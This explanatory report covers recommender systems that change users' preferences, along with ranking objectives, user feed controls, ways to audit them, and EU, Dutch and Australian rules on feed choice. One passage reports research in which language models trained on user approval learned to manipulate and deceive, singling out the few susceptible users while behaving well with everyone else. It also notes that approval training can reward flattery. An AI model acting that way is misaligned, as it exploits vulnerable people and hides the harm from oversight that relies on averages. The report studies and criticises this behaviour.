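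For Ruth's feed, the planner therefore scores every future divisive item at 0.5, her click rate before the planner acts, regardless of what it plans to show her first. Six divisive items then score 3.0 and six calm ones 3.6. The planner can still look ahead, for instance to avoid showing her the same joke twice, but changing how likely she is to click on divisive items doesn't raise a plan's score.

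A small simulation in the paper shows how this differs from a penalty. A software agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, while an agent with the path-specific objective goes the long way round. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the second agent takes the short path, because it has no reason to act as though the person were still there. Similarly, if Ruth's friends interest her in rowing, the feed can follow her new interest. A penalty for moving away from her starting preferences would give the feed a reason to discourage that interest.

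The approach assumes that preferences are stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to change them is unlikely to change them for the worse by accident. When Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in the simulated news feed that Krueger and colleagues had built, it slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy. But users in that simulation became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a random feed caused some drift, and accurate feeds caused more because they kept returning to the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the content a person finds most interesting, given how they see the world now, may be the content that radicalises them. In that case, a feed that simply predicted interest well would radicalise them even if it had no incentive to do so.

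Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate. In the simulation, the researchers protected users' interests but left the system free to build their loyalty, because they considered it fair to earn loyalty through good service. That is reasonable for most people, but less so for those who set limits on their own use and then can't keep to them.

The calculation is also difficult. Experiments can isolate the part of the reward that passes through preferences only for effects that take a single step, so for other effects designers need a simulation or strong assumptions. Both 2022 proposals are best read as early theory, since the researchers tested them only on simulated users. Platforms have since made more use of a simpler idea.

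### Ranking by what people say they want

Engagement can mislead even a company that wants to please its users. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

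Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self keeps watching whenever an item appeals to it. Otherwise, the forward-looking self decides whether to continue, and it also decides whether to open the app at all. Suppose Ruth's forward-looking self wants ten items on average and gets 1.5 units of value from each, while the time each item takes would be worth 1 unit elsewhere. If p is the chance that an item appeals to her impulsive self, she watches an average of p/(1 − p) more items after her forward-looking self has had enough.

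| Chance that an item hooks her | Average items watched | Value minus cost of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

As the feed gets better at hooking her, her sessions grow longer and her benefit shrinks. In the last row she would be better off staying away, so if Ruth foresees this, she deletes the app. The company would see engagement rise steadily until she left. It also can't tell from a session's length whether she is hooked or the content has improved. If better content made her want fourteen items and nothing hooked her, she would also watch fourteen on average, but gain 7 units instead of 1.

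Kleinberg and colleagues treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's real ones. That is a moral assumption, though most people who have eaten more than they meant to would accept it. It suggests asking people between sessions what they want.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They asked users about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but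 rated its political tweets 0.18 lower.

The researchers then used the answers to build a third feed from the ten tweets each user wanted most. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

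When two tweets had the same rating, Milli and colleagues put the less hostile one first. This small change greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. A platform would have far more than twenty tweets to choose from, so it might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The study covered only one moment in each person's feed, so it cannot show how people would have changed after months of getting what they asked for.

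Companies that can't survey everyone could at least choose more carefully among the behaviours they already record. Epstein and colleagues found that X's algorithm amplified posts at odds with users' values, and they also examined which actions matched those values. Likes and reposts matched fairly well, but replies matched poorly and, among Democrats, ran slightly against their values, perhaps because people often reply to object. X's August weights gave a predicted reply about ten times the weight of a like. Lowering that ratio would be easy and probably sensible, though this part of the study rests on 961 actions by only 149 people.

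Facebook now uses survey answers to rank short videos, according to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that randomly selected surveys in the feed ask "How well does this video match your interests?", with five possible answers. Meta says the change brought up more niche, high-quality videos and increased satisfaction, engagement and retention. These results weaken the claim that ranking videos by users' survey answers would hurt a platform's business.

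However, the survey question concerns Ruth's interests at the time she answers, including any that the feed produced. Training a planner to raise survey scores would therefore reward it for changing her interests, just as training it on clicks would. Asking whether she is glad to have those interests would come closer to measuring reflective endorsement.

### Which of a person's preferences should count?

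Ruth's preferences change over time, and each of these remedies depends on a choice about which ones to count. The planner serves her preferences as they develop, the penalty gives weight to her earlier ones, and a survey usually records her current ones. Carroll and colleagues (2024) examine whether any such choice is safe. In their version of reinforcement learning, the reward for an outcome depends on the person's state of mind (their preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the system's actions can change, whereas in the standard version it is fixed.

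The paper's main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one anyway, he rates that action at −100 and becomes a believer. He then rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever there are three or more rounds. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, because the original Bob would never want the system to convert him and the converted Bob would always want it to.

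The mathematics can't determine whether Bob was right before or after his views changed. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome. If the system instead recommended rowing videos to Ruth, who found them dull until she tried the sport, the case for respecting only her first opinion would look much weaker.

They compare eight objectives that a designer might reasonably choose.

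| What the system maximises | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Each moment's outcome, as the person judges it then | It pays to make people easier to please |
| The whole period, as the person judges it at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the reason to change people is even stronger |
| The whole period, as the person judged things at the start | The person is stuck with old preferences, and may end up miserable |
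| Outcomes judged by the preferences the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people develop better preferences, and can still influence them badly |
| Each moment's outcome, provided that preferences develop as they would have without the system | It blocks welcome influence, and often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Only the next outcome | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
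| Outcomes judged by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the set |
| Only what every version of the person would prefer to having no system | Often the only thing that qualifies is doing nothing |

Ruth's six rounds illustrate the first three rows, if clicks stand for her judgement. Divisive items are worth 4.4 by her judgement at each moment and 5.4 by her judgement at the end, when she would value each of the six at 0.9. They are worth only 3.0 by her judgement at the start, so the third objective protects her. But if she began the six rounds already at 0.9, after a year with another feed, the third objective would favour divisive items and keep favouring them even if she lost her taste for them.

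Rewarding a system for satisfying a user's starting preferences doesn't guarantee that it will leave those preferences alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system rewarded for fulfilling his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

These invented cases prove that each of the eight objectives can fail somewhere, but not that each would fail badly in a feed, and some are riskier in practice than others. The last objective looks useless for a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people. But a feed that "does nothing" can still be a usable product, because it can show posts by date from accounts the person follows. A platform can therefore be more cautious on sensitive subjects than a therapist can.

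None of the eight objectives directly scores how a change in preferences came about. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no explicit way for people to approve or disapprove of changes in their own preferences, and suggest adding one. Without one, such an objective can reflect that Ruth now likes rowing, but not whether she was persuaded or worn down.

Chat assistants face the same difficulty when developers train them on approval. Carroll and colleagues observe that the standard method, in which people compare finished answers, resembles the second row of the table because it rewards whatever leaves the judge satisfied at the end, which can include flattery, an air of authority or leaving out awkward facts. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports experiments in which language models trained on the approval of simulated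 users learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to target those users while behaving well with everyone else, so the problem would hardly show in an average over all users. Filtering the training data with a second model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

### Limiting what the company rewards

No formula is safe by itself, so a company also has to limit how it chooses between formulas. A good time to do this is when it decides whether to launch a new version, because a version that scores higher by changing what people value will look like a success in an ordinary test.

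Suppose the company tests a calm version of Ruth's feed against a divisive one and finds that the divisive one earns 0.8 more clicks per person. It can split that gain into two parts. If people's preferences had not changed, the divisive version would have earned 3.0 clicks per person, 0.6 fewer than the calm one. The change in preferences added 1.4. The divisive version's whole advantage therefore came from changing what people preferred, and it served their original preferences less well than the calm version did.

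A company could estimate the first part from how people respond in their first days with a new version, before it has had much time to affect them. It could estimate the second by returning both groups to the same feed and checking whether their choices still differ. These estimates would be rough, but the company can't separate the two parts using total engagement alone.

The launch rule could then count a gain only if it remains when preferences are held constant, or if people who have seen how the feed changed them say they approve. On subjects such as politics, body weight and self-worth, the company could also limit how far the feed shifts people's preferences, whatever the gain. The people affected should help the company decide where to set that limit. Engineers can apply the launch rule to any ranking system, even one that nobody can fully explain, because the rule depends only on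 how the system affects people.

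## How to build user controls that the system obeys

A company can't tell from Ruth's clicks that she has decided to give running less of her attention, however carefully it chooses its ranking objective, so she has to tell it. The large platforms offer several ways to do this, and since December 2025 Instagram, Threads and Facebook have begun to accept instructions in her own words. How much control this gives her depends on what the software does with an instruction, especially once she starts pausing over marathon videos again.

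### Why a request can stop working

Suppose a marathon video scores 0.8 and a friend's holiday photos score 0.5. Ruth asks for less running, and the system subtracts 0.4 from the score of every running post. The video falls to 0.4, so the photos come first. Over the next two weeks, she watches a few running clips to the end, and the model raises the video's score to 0.95. Ruth hasn't changed her settings and the system still subtracts 0.4, but the video now scores 0.55 and returns to the top of her feed.

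The subtraction works only while the video leads the best alternative by less than 0.4. That lead can grow even if Ruth never watches another running clip. If her friends post less and the best alternative scores only 0.35, the video wins even after the subtraction, though its original score hasn't changed.

A hard exclusion would have kept running posts out in both cases, because it removes them before the system scores anything. X handles muted words this way, but it treats a tap on "not interested" as evidence about what Ruth will do next. With August's weight of −43.2, if one tap raised the predicted chance of another by one percentage point for similar videos, each video's score would fall by 0.432, more than twice the total score of Ruth's fitness video. That penalty is large, but it lasts only while the predicted chance stays raised.

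### From feedback buttons to hard exclusions

The table lists the main types of control, roughly in order of how firmly they bind the ranking.

| Control | What Ruth gives the system | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | A reaction to one post | The scores of that post and similar ones |
| Topic setting | "More" or "less" for a named subject | How often the system recommends the subject |
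| Slider | An amount for a source or quality | The mix of candidates, or the weights in the score |
| Written request | A sentence | Whatever the software takes the sentence to mean |
| Editable profile | A correction to her inferred interests | The interests that guide later recommendations |
| Reset | An order to forget | All personalised recommendations, until the system learns again |
| Hard exclusion | A word, account or subject to leave out | Which posts can appear at all |

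Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in October 2022 and later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, which still uses the old names, says that a tap temporarily changes the ranking score of the post and others like it, but doesn't say for how long. The same page lists the chance that a user will click "Show more" among the system's predictions, so Facebook uses the button both as an instruction and as a response to predict.

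When a user rejects an author, Instagram stops showing that author's posts but only attempts to demote similar content, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*. This difference is understandable, since software can identify an account exactly but has to guess what counts as similar. As a result, Ruth can reject one trainer and still see posts from fifty others.

TikTok's topic settings cover more than ten broad subjects, including sports, nature and travel. Engadget's *TikTok is making it easier to control what is (and isn't) in your "For You" feed* describes a slider for each subject, which the user drags towards "see more" or "see less". TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) warns that the settings "won't eliminate any topics entirely". Ruth could turn sports down, but she would see less rowing as well as fewer marathons. Netsafe's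 *Control your scroll*, a one-page guide to TikTok from a New Zealand online-safety organisation, makes a stronger promise about the "not interested" button, saying that similar videos, topics or trends "won't be recommended to you". This promise needs testing, because it would be odd if one tap did more than a slider at its lowest setting.

Sliders can also control the recommender itself. Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta built MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky, to let users adjust all three of its stages. In the settings DiResta and Kramer show, 30% of candidate posts come from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% from popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others. Another slider sets how far back the feed looks, from a few hours to a week.

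MySky then scores each post for how likely the user is to engage with it and for how constructive it is, and the user sets the weight of each score. Suppose a heated argument scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, while a patient answer to a beginner's question scores 0.5 and 0.7. If MySky takes a weighted average of the two scores, equal weights give the argument 0.55 and the answer 0.60. With 80% of the weight on engagement, the argument gets 0.76 and the answer 0.54. The user can also adjust a slider for politics, and the last stage penalizes repeated authors and topics.

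Ruth could use these sliders to reduce the share of her feed based on her past interests to zero. The engagement score would still favour whatever she tends to like, so she would have to lower that too. MySky has more than 60,000 daily users, which is good evidence that a feed that lets users see and adjust its workings can succeed outside a laboratory. But people who sign up for such a feed are unusually interested in controls, and we can't tell from the number of users how many ever move a slider.

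Written requests let Ruth ask for things that no menu includes. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, she can publish a post that begins "Dear Algo" and say what she wants to see more or less of. Her feed then changes for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Other people can repost her request to apply it to their own feeds, which is a clever way to share settings. But the request has to be public, so someone who wants fewer dieting videos must tell everyone who reads their posts.

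The three-day limit also works better for requests to see more of something than for requests to see less. Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* quotes Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, as saying that engaging with a lot of the requested content "should teach the main algo" to keep showing it. A request for more rowing can become permanent if Ruth enjoys the result. A request for less running gives her nothing to engage with, and her old record of watching marathons may still be there when the request expires.

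In October 2026, Facebook began letting people write requests about what appears in their main feed and short videos. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook may also ask follow-up questions after someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested". The answers could help Facebook interpret the tap, since "Not interested" on a marathon video doesn't show whether the user objects to the sport, the trainer or the music. However, Facebook combines what people write with its existing signals, so a request is only one of many influences on what they see.

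Instagram's "Your Algorithm" is an editable profile that shows people an AI-written summary of the topics that shape their recommendations and lets them add topics or ask for more or less of each. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* reports that it spread from the short-video tab in December 2025 to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. One change now applies in all three places, but the announcement gives no duration for it. Facebook has a similar list, and *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports from Meta's engineering blog that a newly added interest there gets extra weight for a limited period.

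An editable profile is only as useful as the categories in it. The headline of *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) adds the exception "unless you want to see more posts from accounts you follow". Ruth wants this because she would rather see her friends than strangers. To get it, she has to leave the recommended feed for another, such as the chronological or "Favorites" feed.

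A reset, which TikTok and Instagram both offer, discards the whole profile, so it erases the record of Ruth's interest in rowing and paintings as well as marathons. On Instagram she can keep the accounts she follows, but the system starts personalising again from whatever she does next. A reset may therefore have very little effect after a month.

The strictest controls keep material out entirely. TikTok's keyword filters restrict any video containing a word on the user's list, and in June 2025 TikTok reported that people had used them to filter more than 200 million words. TikTok also introduced a version that uses AI to catch synonyms and shows users which extra words it is blocking. Meta's *User Control* describes a similar list and gives the example of a vegetarian who hides suggested posts captioned "meat" or "steak". Meta's users can also switch off political recommendations or pause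 all suggested posts for 30 days.

Even these controls can miss relevant posts or remove irrelevant ones. Ruth's filter would miss a video of a woman running along a beach at dawn, captioned "5am again", because it contains no matching word, while a filter on "marathon" would remove the museum's notice of a film marathon. Written requests could solve this if software could apply them to every post on a platform quickly enough.

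### Turning a sentence into a score

A large language model can read Ruth's request, read a post and judge whether the two fit. But a platform may have billions of posts, and the model would have to judge each one separately. Judging only the few hundred candidates already chosen for her would take less computation, but if all of them are about running, reordering them won't show her any paintings.

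In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) propose doing most of this work in advance. They developed the method on MovieLens, a public collection of about 32 million film ratings. One language model generated requests that MovieLens users might make, in ten categories that included passing moods, lasting dislikes and hopes for personal growth. Another rated how well randomly chosen films matched each request, producing 220,000 examples that each contained a request, a film and a rating.

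They then trained two smaller models to imitate those ratings. One converts a user's request into a list of numbers, and the other converts a film into a list of the same length. Multiplying the lists position by position and adding the results gives an estimate of the rating. Suppose the same method turns Ruth's request for news of her friends into (0.9, 0.1), a friend's dinner photograph into (0.8, 0.2) and a marathon video into (0.1, 0.9). The photograph scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74, and the video scores 0.18. Real lists are far longer, and their individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

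The system can calculate the list for every item before anyone asks for anything. When Ruth writes a request, it has to convert only that one sentence, and the rest is fast arithmetic. It can therefore use her request to find candidates as well as to order them. The estimate, v, joins the usual score like this:

Score(u, i, r) = base(u, i) + w · v(u, i, r)

Here r is the request, base is the ordinary ranking score of item i for user u, and w is the weight on the request. Carroll and colleagues got better results in their experiments by ranking the films separately on each part and then combining the two rankings, probably because the raw scores for the two parts were spread out so differently.

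To test the method, they picked pairs of MovieLens users and tried to make one user's ten recommendations resemble the other's. Filters for genre and decade alone closed most of the gap for users whose tastes were far apart. A language model then simulated a user, writing up to three requests and revising them after seeing the results. This closed roughly 30% of the remaining gap for similar users and up to 45% for dissimilar ones. The simulated user had an advantage over Ruth because it could see the exact list it was trying to reach.

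The team also recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each spent eight minutes looking for ideal recommendations with the filters alone and eight minutes with the filters plus written requests, in varying order. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Filters only | With written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
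| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |

All the differences were statistically significant except those in effort and in films marked "Interested". Participants liked being able to describe a mood that matched no genre, and one kept her request vague because she didn't want to get exactly what she asked for.

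These results are encouraging but narrow. Film enthusiasts looking for something to watch have a clear aim and good reason to state it, unlike most people opening a feed. Nineteen people are too few to establish that written requests don't reduce engagement, and eight minutes is too short to test whether the system still follows a request after the user has acted against it for a month.

The study also set w at 0.995. If the weights of the two parts add up to 1, as that figure suggests, the request received 99.5% of the weight and past behaviour the rest. A platform could install the same software, set w at 0.05 and truthfully say it takes written requests into account. Carroll and colleagues expect companies to choose the weight through the same experiments they use to set their other weights, though they mention that users could set it themselves. Letting Ruth set it would give her much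 more control, because a company that tests for engagement has a reason to choose a low number.

Even a high weight wouldn't make "never recommend me war movies" a rule. The system adds the request's score to a film's other scores, so a war film that scores well enough elsewhere could still be recommended. The team mentions filtering by a threshold as an alternative, which would drop any film that fits the request too poorly. CTRL-Rec also can't yet handle requests about the whole feed, such as half of one kind and half of another. Ruth's plan to cap fitness posts at a fifth of her feed is such a request, and it needs a rule that counts posts after the system has scored them.

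### Deciding what an instruction means

Much of the difficulty lies in deciding what the user meant. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026), who studies news recommenders, imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring and the friend moves on, but the feed keeps showing stories about the illness. Trattner wants people to be able to correct the system's guess about their interests directly, instead of having to change it gradually through what they read.

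Such a correction needs a clear scope. A reader who wants to keep a local newspaper but see fewer disaster videos is making requests about a source, a subject and a style of coverage. Trattner argues that an instruction about recommendations should leave followed accounts and search alone unless the user asks otherwise. Under that rule, Ruth could pause recommendations about running without hiding her sister's first race. The interface should also show how the system has interpreted a request, so she can correct a misunderstanding before it shapes her feed for weeks.

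Scope also affects how many mistakes a control makes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate posts are about running. Software that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will let 10 running posts through and remove 18 posts that Ruth wanted. Flagging more doubtful cases would catch more running posts but also remove more of the others. That stricter setting is right for hiding dieting videos from someone recovering from an eating disorder, but not for hiding running posts from someone who is bored with marathons, so the choice should depend on what the user is trying to avoid.

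Controls need to be equally precise about duration. Trattner distinguishes reducing a subject, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice, but a "not interested" button doesn't let users choose between these. Hiding a subject for three days is sensible for avoiding spoilers of a television series but nearly useless for changing a habit. The simplest remedy is to ask users how long the instruction should last, show the end date on the screen and remind them when it arrives.

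The hardest choice is how the system should respond when Ruth's later behaviour conflicts with her instruction. Trattner proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, while a softer "show less" may keep adapting to the user's behaviour. Trattner is right to treat them differently, because a pause, like a limit on viewing time, is a commitment Ruth makes before she is tempted.

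The objection is that people do change their minds, and sometimes show it by what they watch. A system could ask whether they have instead of guessing. If Ruth pauses running posts but keeps searching for them, the system could ask her the next day whether she wants to end the pause. It shouldn't ask while she is watching, or so often that she dismisses the question without reading it, as many people do with cookie banners.

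Explanations help Ruth see whether the system is doing what she asked. Instagram puts labels such as "From Running" on posts it recommends because of a listed interest, and tapping the label opens the settings. Threads marks posts that appear because of a request. Platforms can't label a post that isn't shown, but a weekly count of what an exclusion removed, with a few examples, would reveal errors that Ruth would otherwise never notice. Trattner also wants platforms to explain what replaces the removed posts. If dieting posts replace the running posts Ruth excluded, she is worse off even though the system did what she asked.

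Undoing an instruction should be as easy as giving one. Many people forget what they blocked two years ago, so they need a list of every instruction in force. Threads provides such a list for its requests, according to Social Media Today.

According to Trattner, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete and permanent resets, and feedback with swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when assessing whether platforms meet their duties to children under the DSA. Trattner would extend the principle of persistence to adults, and there seems to be little reason for an adult's refusal to expire sooner than a child's.

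After a teenager permanently resets her profile, the company may soon build much the same one again. If she wants to stop seeing one subject, an exclusion that survives the reset will help her more. A permanent reset also can't be undone, so the platform could first set her old profile aside and let her try a fresh feed for two weeks, then delete the old profile once she confirms.

### Testing whether a control works

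In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, audited YouTube's feedback buttons using data that volunteers shared through a browser extension. Carroll and colleagues cite Mozilla's research as evidence that such controls are often ineffective. Researchers know much less about controls introduced since the audit, such as written requests and editable profiles. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*, in November 2026 Cameron Moy, a doctoral student, identified nine common types of control across YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook, and found "little understanding" of how they alter feeds.

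An auditor could find out with matched accounts, in a test that anyone with the same script could repeat:

1. Create many accounts with the same stated age, region and followed accounts. Have each one watch the same mix of videos, including plenty about running, for two weeks.
2. Record the share of running posts in each feed for a week. This is the baseline, and it also shows how far identical accounts drift apart by chance.
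3. Choose half the accounts at random and have them use the control. Leave the others alone, and keep everyone's viewing the same.
4. Have people who don't know which account is which classify the recommended posts.
5. Measure again after a day and after a month. Then have every account watch five running videos to the end, and measure once more.

The results might look like this (again with invented numbers):

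| Share of running posts | Baseline | After one day | After 30 days | After five running videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that asked for less | 40% | 12% | 14% | 31% |
| Other accounts | 40% | 38% | 36% | 44% |
| Reduction due to the control | – | 68% | 61% | 30% |

Here the control works well at first and holds for a month, but five videos undo about half of its effect. This might be acceptable if the company had promised only to "show less", but if it had promised to exclude running, the control would have failed on the first day.

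An auditor should then test the limits of each promise. A 30-day pause should still work on the twenty-ninth day and after the company updates its model. Reversing the instruction should bring the subject back. The auditor should phrase written requests in several ways, since software that handles "more rowing" correctly may mishandle "nothing about running unless it's from my sister". The auditor should also check what replaced the running posts, in case the feed has swapped one fitness obsession for another.

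Scripted accounts behave more regularly than people do, and a platform that recognises them could treat them differently. Repeating the test with volunteers, who would let software record their feeds and assign them a control at random, would guard against both problems. A smaller volunteer trial could confirm the scripted results at reasonable cost. Neither test would measure whether the controls improve people's lives. Trattner makes this point about resets, which could work as advertised without reducing polarization or improving anyone's mental health.

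### Who has to do the work

Most people rarely use the controls they have, according to industry research that Carroll and colleagues cite. They may not know the controls exist, or may have tried one and seen no change, so low use doesn't necessarily mean they are content, as companies could assume. As with time limits, the people who most need a control may be the least likely to look for it.

Low use also weakens the controls. Meta (2022) reported that "Show more" and "Show less" produce fewer data points than likes and other interactions, which generate billions of examples. A model that learns from both will get far more data on what people click than on what they reject. CTRL-Rec partly avoids this problem because its training examples come from a language model and don't depend on how many people press a button.

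A more basic objection is that controls make users responsible for repairing a product someone else designed. A parent writing in The Markup describes going through their son's YouTube page and choosing "Don't recommend channel" on one objectionable video after another. The parent calls this "hand-to-hand combat with the algorithm" and would much rather pick a suitable recommender from a menu.

The objection is strongest against controls that expire. To block posts about running from her Threads feed for a year, Ruth would have to post a new request every three days, or about 122 in all, while setting one lasting exclusion would take a minute. Lasting controls are less work as well as firmer, so a company that wants people to use its controls should start by making them last. Ruth could also save work by copying a good request from a friend with the same problem, provided she can see what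 it does before it changes her feed.

User controls don't help people who never open the settings, so the default feed has to be acceptable without adjustment. TikTok says it interrupts frequent recommendations of extreme fitness content, which it considers fine occasionally but potentially harmful in large amounts. This protects people who don't know about keyword filters, but it leaves TikTok to decide what counts as extreme. Companies that publish figures on how well their controls work should also publish separate figures on how the feed affects people who have never used them.

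## How to give people a choice of feed

User controls let Ruth adjust a ranking that the platform still designs. If she wants an entirely different ranking, the platform could offer a second feed or let somebody else rank the posts. Lawmakers have mostly required a second feed, because this changes little about how platforms work. Letting outsiders rank posts would take more power from the platform, but it raises harder problems, including who gets to see Ruth's data.

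### What EU law requires

Three articles of the DSA deal with the choice of feed. Article 25 prohibits dark patterns, interface designs that deceive users or impair their ability to choose freely. Article 27 requires platforms' terms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations in plain language. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, users must be able to switch at any time, using a control they can reach directly and easily from the feed. Article 38 applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one option that does not use profiling for each of their recommender systems.

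The non-profiled feed doesn't have to be the default or in date order. A list of the most popular posts in the country would satisfy Article 38. None of the three articles explicitly requires a user's choice to last, and a Dutch court had to decide whether it must.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

According to Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, Instagram and Facebook already had a non-profiled feed, but Meta did not display it prominently. The apps also returned to the profiled feed whenever the user closed them or moved to another section, so users had to choose the non-profiled feed again each time.

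In April 2025 the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained about Meta to the regulator in Ireland, where Meta's EU company is based. Bits of Freedom also negotiated with Meta, without success. In September Bits of Freedom asked the District Court of Amsterdam for urgent provisional orders, because the Netherlands was about to hold a parliamentary election.

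The court ruled on 2 October. According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*, it reasoned that people choose a non-profiled feed deliberately, and that opening another section of the app is not a decision to undo that choice. It also found that making people choose "again and again" tires them of choosing and infringes their autonomy, so the automatic return to a profiled feed breached Article 27 and was also a dark pattern under Article 25. The court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice when they changed sections or reopened the app, and to make the choice easy to reach where it wasn't, including on Facebook's home page and in the short-video sections of both platforms. Meta had two weeks to comply, after which it would owe €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

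Meta replied that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. A higher court suspended the orders until the end of December, so they had no effect on the election that had made the case urgent. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, although technical faults delayed them until mid-March for about 4% of users.

Shortly before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, but said it would contest the finding later in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) therefore dealt mainly with urgency and penalties in its judgment of 10 March. It held that the case was still urgent after the election because the alleged violation affected people's freedom to gather information. It also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance instead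 of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

Bits of Freedom lost on a smaller point. It argued that the downward arrow beside Instagram's "For You" label did not make the other feed easy enough to find, but the judges considered the arrow a common sign for a menu. It also complained that the non-profiled version lacked essential functions, but neither court ruled on this because the organisation had not attached a claim to it. The complaint matters because a platform could keep Ruth's choice permanently and still make the feed she chose unattractive by leaving out functions.

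By May 2026, Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which has yet to rule. The court will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reassess the facts. The orders cover only the Netherlands, as Bits of Freedom stresses in EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026), so people elsewhere in the EU must rely on their own courts or on the European Commission. Meta argues that the Commission and European regulators should handle the matter. Fabbri considers that argument legally unsound but notes that the Commission has not explained in detail what Article 27 requires.

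Whatever the Supreme Court decides, the October ruling gave auditors a simple way to test whether an app keeps a user's choice of feed. They can choose the non-profiled feed, visit another section, close the app and reopen it, then check whether the profiled feed has returned.

### Australia's "My Feed, My Way"

Australia is trying to make the choice harder to overlook. On 8 September 2026 the government published a draft bill for comment that would place a "digital duty of care" on online services. It promised the law would also require social media platforms to notify every user and offer a choice of default feed. Albanese and Wells write in *My feed, My Way* that people could accept personalised recommendations or see only "the friends and creators they choose to follow". The prime minister promised those over 16 a "genuine and enduring choice", according to Michigan Public's *Australian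 social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026).

The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) did not mention this plan. It allowed the communications minister to require "user empowerment tools", which let people manage how a service's design features work for them. Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care* (2026), a law firm's analysis, pointed out that the requirements would depend on the wording of a later ministerial instrument. It also doubted whether a platform could comply by letting people fine-tune their recommendations instead of switching them off.

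Many critics thought the choice was too crude. In *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, Angus, Burgess and Third (2026) argued that picking between two feeds defined by the platform gives people only limited agency. They suggested feeds that put a user's favourite accounts first, or that let users change what the ranking aims for. An expert reaction published by Scimex (2026) similarly argued that the choice is too crude for people who want a few recommendations among posts from accounts they follow.

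The Greens and the campaign group Teach Us Consent called for a stronger default, under which platforms would need explicit consent before showing anyone algorithmic content, according to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*. The conservative opposition called the bill censorship. That may be a reasonable objection to the bill's broad duties to prevent harm, but it is a weak one to letting Ruth choose which feed opens first.

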